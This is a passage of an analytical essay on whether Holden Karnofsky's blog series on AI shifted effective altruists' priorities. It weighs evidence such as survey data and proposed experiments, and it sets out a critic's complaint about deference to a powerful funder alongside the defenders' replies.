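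Berger's account is strong evidence that the argument alone wasn't enough for at least one well-informed person, but it doesn't show that the argument had no effect on him. Having already thought about what automated research could do may lead someone to change careers when a new model appears, rather than only be impressed by it. The series could have mattered in this way even if hardly any readers changed their priorities on finishing it.

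An experiment would give better evidence. Groups that run introductory courses on effective altruism could randomly assign the series to half of their participants and something else about AI to the other half, then ask everyone a year later about their priorities, donations and work. If the series raised the share who call AI a top priority from 30% to 35%, the organizers would need about 1,400 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting it, which is more in total than rated the causes in the 2024 survey.

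An easier method would be to ask people who moved into AI work what persuaded them and when. If many of them named the series and had begun to change course between July 2021 and November 2022, it would be hard to attribute their move to ChatGPT, which was released at the end of that period. Grant and job applications from those months would be better evidence, because people remember their reasons poorly.

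### The complaint about deference

The 2023 critic thought the series had persuaded people for bad reasons. When new research scholars discussed the drafts at an introductory meeting, the critic could hardly believe that such clever people accepted an unusual worldview based on informal argument. The critic didn't think Karnofsky's expertise and record justified so much trust.

The critic decided that "deference" wasn't quite the right word. People enjoyed belonging to a group that had discovered urgent truths the rest of the world had missed, so the unlikeliness of the claim was part of its appeal. Young people who joined the movement looking for meaning might have been especially susceptible. Vagueness also protected the series from criticism, because finding the exact flaw in a vague argument takes a lot of work. Most critics don't bother, and readers then take the lack of criticism as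 a good sign.

Karnofsky's position as a funder makes the worry more serious, though the critic described him only as respected and powerful. Open Philanthropy had funded much of the research on AI safety, so many of the people best able to find mistakes in the series had a reason not to annoy it. The critic thanked Open Philanthropy for support received while writing the critique, which is slight evidence that its funding did not silence critics, but the number of people who kept quiet is unknown.

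Defenders of the series say that nobody should judge blog posts as philosophy papers. They can also point out that skeptics did attack the series, as Karnofsky had hoped. Garfinkel, Hanson and Singer all disputed parts of it within months. A forum member wrote a rebuttal called *Why this isn't the most important century*, and one commenter strongly upvoted it because ideas that challenged established ones deserved more discussion. The commenter thought the forum had too little of this, which is close to the critic's own complaint.

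The survey results fit both sides. In 2022 only 23% of respondents thought the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics, and in 2024 people who rated AI highly were more likely than others to reject deferring to them. They might be thinking for themselves or deferring to the movement's own leaders. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to long-run causes, compared with 26% of less engaged ones. Members may come to favor these causes because they learn the arguments or because people around them favor them, or members who disagree may gradually leave.
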